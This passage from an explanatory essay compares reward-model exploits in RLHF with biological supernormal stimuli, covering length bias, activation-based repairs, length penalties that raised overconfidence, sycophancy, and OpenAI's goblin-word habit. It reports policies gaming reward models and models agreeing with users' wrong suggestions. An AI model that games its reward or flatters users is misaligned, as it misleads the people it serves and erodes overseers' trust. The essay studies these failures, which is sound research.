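Vagueness and jargon account for nearly all of the improvement. Bharadwaj's team attribute the slight worsening on structure and sycophancy to overcorrection. The reward models had chosen structured answers about as often as people did and sycophantic ones a little less often, so there was no excess to remove. The new pairs also show each feature only in losing answers, so the models learn to penalize lists even where they help. The worsening could be noise, though, because there were only about 100 pairs per feature and the human judges often disagreed.

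*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) used pairs of answers with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. It reports less length bias and more concise policies. However, one of its accuracy tests used only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so that test could not reveal overcorrection.

### Removing a direction from the activations

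Fein and colleagues repaired finished reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. The team averaged the activations for verbose correct maths solutions, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length one. For any new answer with activations h, they computed

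h_new = h − α(p·h)p

and let the last layer score h_new. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that lies along p.

Suppose the reward model had only two activations, averaging (1, 2) for concise answers and (5, 2) for verbose ones. Only the first number differs, so the repair sets it to zero for every answer. If the second number reflects correctness, the reward model can still tell right answers from wrong ones.

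Removing length from the reward narrowed the gap between the scores of verbose and concise solutions, both in DeBERTa, which favoured padding, and in the newer reward models that penalise it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as expected when a penalty is removed. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

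Removing a direction for hedging also worked. Afterwards, the reward models still preferred a direct answer on questions where they had ranked the correct answer first, but preferred a hedged answer on the others. Removing a third direction reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list, but the reduction was clear in only three of the five models.

Stated confidence was harder to isolate. Fully removing the confidence direction raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged. The direction apparently carried real information as well as bias in Skywork-Llama-8B, which was the better calibrated of the two before removal.

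The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly unaided, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The five models favored the suggested answer 24–63% of the time when it was wrong and 60–99.6% of the time when it was correct. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. In the two-number example, the same number would represent both kinds of agreement. Fein and colleagues also judge the method unsuited to the preference for particular models' writing styles, because that preference is mixed with content and can have several sources.

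Other results are more encouraging about sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman computed a sycophancy score from a reward model's activations and subtracted it from the model's reward. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this made best-of-N sampling select less flattering feedback on poems, but nobody measured whether the feedback was still good.

### A shorter, less accurate chatbot

Lamparth's team tested what else changes when a policy trains under a length charge. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general prompts from a dataset called UltraFeedback, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. The reward was

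r − λ × tokens/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, so at λ = 8 an extra 50 tokens cost 4 points. They trained four policies at each setting, for 600 steps each. They then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and TriviaQA, whose questions have no options to choose from.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
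| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The length penalty shortened answers as intended. At λ = 8, it also made the policy less accurate on open questions and more confident in its answers, while MMLU accuracy held steady. Training without the penalty had neither harmful effect, so the penalty caused both. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly.

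The team call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the policy could no longer gain reward through length, so optimisation pushed it towards confidence instead. The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the damage. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of them because the policy became less accurate without lowering its confidence to match. The researchers also did not check whether the reward model favoured stated confidence in these policies' answers. They tested one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and the accuracy figure at λ = 8 has a wide 95% interval, from 29% to 52%.

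### Why other features move

A charge for length can still change confidence without mentioning it. Hedges take up words, and Skywork-Llama-8B already gave lower scores to hedged answers.

The covariance rule for weak optimisation makes this precise. It is exact at any strength if the features follow bell curves in the starting model's answers and the reward is a straight line in each of them. With a charge of c points per word, the average of any feature g changes by

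[Cov(g, r) − c × Cov(g, length)] / β.

If longer answers tend to contain more hedges, the second covariance is positive and the charge reduces hedging.

Suppose the starting model's answers average 200 words, with a standard deviation of 80, and two hedges, with a standard deviation of one. The correlation between length and number of hedges is 0.3. The reward model adds 0.005 points per word and deducts 0.1 points per hedge, and β is 0.1.

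| Policy | Average length | Hedges per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 200 words | 2.0 |
| Trained on the original reward | 496 | 2.2 |
| Trained with a charge of 0.005 per word | 176 | 1.0 |

*An illustration with invented numbers.*

The original reward penalised hedging, but the reward for length offset that penalty because long answers contained more hedges. Cancelling the reward for length removed this offset. If length and hedging had been unrelated in the starting model's answers, the policy would have ended up with one hedge per answer whether or not the reward for length was cancelled.

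### The limits of a fixed test set

Benchmarks test reward models on a fixed set of answers. Suppose two developers apply the same length penalty to the same reward model, but only one starts with a chatbot that hedges more in longer answers. Their benchmark results are identical, yet the penalty changes how much that chatbot hedges and not the other.

Lamparth and colleagues proved a general version of this. They constructed four starting models that give the same results on every possible test using a fixed set of answers, even a test that includes each answer's true quality. The repair works on the first model. On the second, it improves quality but shifts another bias. On the third, it shifts another bias without improving quality, and on the fourth, it lowers quality without shifting another bias.

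They also proved that testers can tell these outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the repair, if they measure true quality and every other relevant feature. In practice, both are hard to measure. The team recommend at least tracking length, confidence and sycophancy across two or more starting models, though this would still miss less obvious features. A separate audit they cite found that Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in their own experiment, rewarded invented quotations and triple spaces between words.

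A repair can also appear to work when tested across prompts but fail among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers that best-of-N sampling compares. Lamparth's team generated 64 answers to each prompt and applied the curve-fitting repair of Huang and colleagues to five reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same-prompt correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, so a mild preference for longer answers became a stronger preference for shorter ones.

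Fein's activation method reduced the same correlation to about 0.04, but Fein and Lamparth each worked on both papers, so they were comparing their own method with Huang's. They also used the same setting of Huang's method for all five reward models. Most of the differences in answer quality were small. Huang's team reported consistent gains when they trained policies on the corrected reward.

### Thirty published repairs

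Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published repairs. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the team's own tests. Twelve others, including *ODIN*, improved the trained or selected answers, but their developers did not check enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining 13 had no clear measurement of the repair's effect on quality. None of the 30 met the team's demanding standard for showing that a bias had been removed rather than moved, but missing that standard is not evidence that a repair failed.

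### Several cues at once

These repairs suggest that a reward model's score combines several cues, much as a cichlid's attack depends on several features of its rival. Removing length from a reward leaves the penalty for hedging and the preference for bold text, just as Ross-Smith's rod would still be red without its stripes. Some cues are also harder to separate than others. Fein's team removed most of the response to length and kept the response to correctness, but they could not do the same for agreement.

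The effect on the remaining cues depends on how the cues correlate in the policy's answers, which is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit users whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjusting for differences between models and posts. A length penalty might therefore encourage this kind of sycophancy. Another experiment they cite suggests the opposite, because training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both.

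An answer of ordinary length can therefore still be supernormal. If it omits hedges, agrees with the user and bolds its main points, it may outscore a better answer even though no single feature is extreme.

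## Where does the comparison with supernormal stimuli fail?

Reward models also give high scores to features that have no obvious connection with quality. A supernormal stimulus exaggerates a cue that accompanied something valuable, so an arbitrary quirk doesn't qualify, however high its score.

### Question marks, apologies and house styles

When Stiennon and his colleagues optimised their Reddit summaries too heavily, the summaries included tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Even these could have started from a useful cue, since many Reddit posts ask for advice and a good summary of such a post has to mention what the writer wants to know. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. That preference could have a similar origin, because an apology often opens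 a refusal, which is the right response to a harmful request. Both explanations are guesses, but they show how hard it is to prove that a cue never carried information.

The preference for particular models' writing styles raises the same difficulty. Fein and colleagues used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to analyze 4,800 answers to real users' prompts. For each answer, they calculated how probable the text was under one model and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the text is unusually typical of that model. They correlated this measure with the scores from five reward models.

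The correlations were weak on average (0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size), but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the styles of individual language models. These stronger correlations correspond to 4–16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked the answers. A policy from a favoured model family could therefore gain reward without changing how it writes.

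If the favoured models also wrote the better answers in the preference data, their style was evidence of quality there. The measure doesn't separate style from content, so part of the correlation may reflect better content.

### The goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase with GPT-5.4 was larger, and it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of ChatGPT's other responses.

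OpenAI then compared training answers to the same problem with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with creatures higher. The company doesn't explain why. A creature metaphor can be playful, so it may have been a fair sign of the style the reward was meant to encourage. In that case the goblins did exaggerate a cue, but it was a cue for playfulness rather than for a better answer. The usage figures show that the habit became more common, but not that individual answers contained more goblins.

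The later spread of creature words fits the comparison less well. As these words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions, where the reward didn't apply. Model-written answers also went into the supervised training data for later models. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

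The idea of a supernormal stimulus explains why an animal responds to an object in front of it, but not why whatever produces the object would keep producing it for an audience that never rewarded it.

### Hidden preferences

In 1993, Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist proposed a broader idea, which they called hidden preferences. They trained small neural networks, standing in for pollinators, to tell apart flowers with petals of different lengths, and the networks also acquired biases towards flowers that were not in their training. An ornament that matches such a bias can succeed even if it has never given the receiver any information. In a second paper that year, *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Enquist and Arak called such biases inevitable in any mechanism that recognises signals.

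A reward model can score any possible text, including kinds that no rater ever compared, and it may well score some of these above any good answer. Skywork-Llama-8B's reward for triple spaces looks more like a hidden preference of this kind than like a gull's preference for large eggs.

Some of these biases may exist before the reward model is trained on comparisons. Lindsay and colleagues note that an animal's bias can originate in a sense organ, such as the retina, as well as in later processing. Similarly, a reward model starts as a language model, which already has tendencies of its own.

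### Built by hand or found by search

Tinbergen and Ross-Smith made each dummy by hand to test an idea about which cue mattered. Exploits in RLHF arise without anyone testing such an idea, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Researchers then have to infer the cue from the exploit, if there is one.

A search can also find much stronger stimuli than a person would think of making. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model of human brain activity to adjust an image step by step, raising the predicted response of an area that specialises in faces. The predicted response to the final image was roughly four times the response to a portrait photograph. The paper calls this a "super-stimulus" effect, but cautions that the model need not be treating the image as a face in any everyday sense. The test used only one photograph and one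 line drawing for comparison, and nobody showed the image to a person in a scanner.

The closer biological case is a signaller that evolves to exploit a receiver, as a cuckoo chick's begging exploits its host. Like RLHF, mutation and selection can find an effective signal without using any knowledge of which cues the receiver responds to. Several biologists have simulated this process with neural networks as the receivers, so their results are unusually relevant to reward models.

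### Do trained networks prefer exaggeration?

In their second paper, Enquist and Arak used a network with an artificial retina of 36 cells. The network learned to accept a crude picture of a bird with a tail two squares long and to reject one with a tail of one square. Afterwards it responded more strongly to birds with still longer tails than to the one it had learned to accept, much as Hanson's pigeons did with colours.

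Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, reports repeating the work with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa without finding this. They started with 20 random networks of the same design and, in each of 10,000 generations, kept the ten best at telling the birds apart and copied them with small mutations. The final networks accepted the correct two-square tail 98.1% of the time and the one-square tail 2.6% of the time. The networks often accepted a three-square tail, but less often than the two-square one. Acceptance still peaked at two squares when the tests included tails of fractional length, made with grey squares.

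Kamo suspects that the original networks had not finished learning, though the 1993 paper described its training too briefly to check this. The choice of rejected examples also affected which birds the networks accepted. Besides the short-tailed bird, the networks learned to reject random patterns of five to eight black squares. When those patterns had only two black squares, the networks accepted a bird with oversized wings almost as often as the correct bird.

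In 1994, Enquist and Arak reported a later simulation in which networks and the patterns shown to them evolved together towards symmetry, as a by-product of recognising objects from different angles. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, found a fault in it. They got the same result when they showed each pattern in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart, but with 16 orientations the patterns evolved towards a single bold colour, and patterns that began symmetrical did not keep their designs. Which colour won depended on the network's random starting weights.

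These simulations undermine the claim that trained networks inevitably prefer exaggerated signals. They fit the evidence on reward models better than that claim does, since newer reward models penalise padding in mathematics and models differ in how they score emoji. Bullock and Cliff also show that a preference can arise without an informative cue, either from an unnatural set of training examples, as with symmetry, or from chance, as with colour.

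Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, argue that very small networks may not behave like the recognition systems of real animals, and that the networks' response to exaggerated signals may not closely parallel peak shift or supernormal responses. They accept that more sophisticated networks reproduce known properties of vision.

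This is a serious objection to using the simulations to explain peacocks. It matters less for RLHF, where the receiver is a neural network that researchers can test directly. But a reward model has billions of connections and reads text, so results from a simulated 36-cell retina can do little more than suggest experiments on it.

### Receivers that start afresh

A gull inherits its preference for large eggs, while each new reward model learns its preferences from data. In *The evolution of signal form*, Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2002) asked whether this difference affects how far a signaller exaggerates.

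An early version of the study appears in Kamo's thesis. The signal had ten elements, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The receiver, a network, had to respond strongly to the signal and weakly to a completely black one. A signal scored higher the closer the response came to its target, and mutant signals replaced their parents if they scored higher. In the inherited version, the network passed to the next generation with mutations. In the learned version, each generation began with a new random network, which trained for a fixed number of steps before responding to the signals being scored.

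Without a penalty for brightness, signals became highly exaggerated in both versions, and with learning receivers every element reached full brightness. With a penalty, signals were dimmer in both versions, but they were brighter with learning receivers than with inherited recognition, provided that the receivers trained for more than about 200 steps. More training reduced the difference without removing it. Kamo attributes the difference to bright signals being quicker to learn and to partly trained networks responding most strongly to signals more extreme than the ones they trained on.

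The KL penalty works like the penalty for brightness, which rose with the square of each element's level. In the earlier example of answer lengths, moving the average by m words incurs a KL penalty of β × m²/(2 × 80²), which also rises with the square of m. Both penalties are therefore small for slight exaggerations but grow quickly for larger ones.

Reward models that are each trained from scratch resemble the learning receivers. The simulation suggests that developers who train them this way may face more exaggeration than developers who keep correcting the same model, especially if training is short. The analogy is loose, because the simulated receiver never saw a signal that it should reject for being too bright, whereas a reward model trained on fresh comparisons of a policy's overlong answers would see answers that it should reject for being too long.

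### A receiver with nothing to lose

A gull that sits on a wooden egg may raise fewer chicks, so a harmful weakness can disappear over generations. When a reward model overrates a bad answer, this harms the users and the developer rather than the model, and the weakness remains until someone notices it. The requirement that the responder be harmed therefore applies to RLHF only if harm to the users and the developer counts as harm to the reward model.

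One reply is that developers play the role of natural selection, but work faster. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model while the policy is still training, using the policy's internal activations. In the paper's illustration, these activations looked clearly different for eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones. A reward model that adapts this way is more like a host species evolving defences against cuckoos than a gull facing a fixed dummy.

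Even so, the correction can come late. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### People as receivers

An exploit can work on the people whose choices trained the reward model as well as on the model itself. Sharma and colleagues found that both sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood that agrees with the user to a correct answer. If a reward model has learned that preference accurately, people are responding to the exaggerated cue, and the model is only reproducing their preference.

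*Machine Love* (2023) already applies the term to people, describing super-stimuli as goods or services that excite human desires more than anything in the ancestral environment did, such as cheesecake and social media. It simulates an agent with needs based on Maslow's hierarchy, a psychological theory that ranks human needs from food and safety upwards. Some locations looked especially good at meeting the agent's need for belonging but met it poorly. The agent preferred these locations and stayed longer the less they met the need, so it flourished less. This attraction was built into the simulation, so the result illustrates how a super-stimulus could harm someone but doesn't show that chatbots are super-stimuli.

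The timing of sycophancy is also a problem for the comparison, because the models that Yang and colleagues followed had acquired most of it before preference training. An evaluator's response to flattery can't explain a habit the model learned by imitation, although it can help explain why later training failed to remove it.

### Rival explanations

Goodhart's law is the usual explanation for these exploits. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, as when schools teach to the test. Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II* lists regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms of the law. The first two lead to different predictions about RLHF.

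In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the score is true quality plus random error, so the highest scores are partly luck. Such error makes optimisation less useful but can't easily explain the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured. It also doesn't explain why a policy would settle on any particular feature.

In the extremal form, a relation holds over the ordinary range and breaks down outside it, so harm should begin where answers leave the range that raters compared. The very long answers in Park's DPO experiments fit this prediction well, but padding at ordinary lengths does not.

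Shortcut learning explains the padding. A network takes a shortcut when it relies on an easy feature that works on its training examples instead of the property its developers intended it to learn. This predicts mistakes even on answers of familiar length and style, whenever the easy feature doesn't match quality. It also predicts that removing the correlation between the two from the training data will remove the preference. Balancing the number of long and short winners did this for Singhal's WebGPT reward model, but not for the one trained on RLCD.

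*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* makes much the same distinction between unfamiliar answers and spurious correlations. It notes that most proposed defences lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain. That should help with unfamiliar answers, but a reward model may be quite certain about a shortcut that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

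Adversarial examples are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to fool a network. Gorton and Lewis (2025) say in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still don't agree on the cause. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it can keep separate, so changing one disturbs others. On this account, reward could jump after an edit that means nothing to any reader and had no link with quality in the data. Adding triple spaces is nearly such an edit. Length, lists and praise differ because they are easy to see and raters respond to them too.

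Susceptibility to adversarial examples only partly separates machines from animals. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) found that slight changes to an image could change which category of object a neuron in a primate's visual system responded to. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that some images made to fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly. Hidden preferences may be the closest equivalent to adversarial examples in the study of animal signals.

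### Does the comparison add a prediction?

Few authors have written about these subjects together. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, discuss animal signals alongside Goodhart's law and ask whether failures in machine learning and ecology share a mechanism or only look alike. They argue that selection on any imperfect measure creates pressure to make the measure worse. *Sensory Optimization* (2019), a paper on neural networks and art, cites an encyclopedia article on supernormal stimuli alongside research on adversarial examples. These two papers, along with *Machine Love* and the brain-model experiment, are the nearest precedents, but they are more about people, art and brains than about the reward models used in RLHF.

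The comparison's most useful contribution could be the prediction that losing answers cause less exaggeration the more they differ from the winning ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist attribute peak shift and supernormal responses to interference between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli that lie close together. In the earlier table of pigeon responses, the unrewarded light was at 560 nm and the peak moved from 550 to 540. If the unrewarded light is at 580 nm instead, the same invented curves give net responses of 80 at 540 nm, 100 at 550 and 70 at 560, so the peak stays at 550.

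The equivalent for a reward model is that losing answers slightly shorter than the winners should create a stronger push towards length than much shorter ones. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.4 points. If the longer answer averages 100 extra words, the simplest fit adds 0.004 points per word. If it averages 10 extra words, the fit adds 0.04 points per word, and the policy's answers grow ten times as much at the same β. Park's results are consistent with this, since slightly longer winners led to much longer answers, but they don't test it.

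Neither form of Goodhart's law makes this prediction, and shortcut learning explains why a reward model would use length but not why it should matter how much shorter the losing answers are. However, the calculation needs only the Bradley–Terry formula, so someone could have reached the prediction without knowing about supernormal stimuli. The calculation also assumes that the win rate stays at 60% as the gap shrinks, whereas raters may hardly notice a difference of ten words. Researchers could test the prediction by keeping the winning answers and the win rate fixed, varying only how much shorter the losing answers are, and measuring how long the trained policy's answers become.
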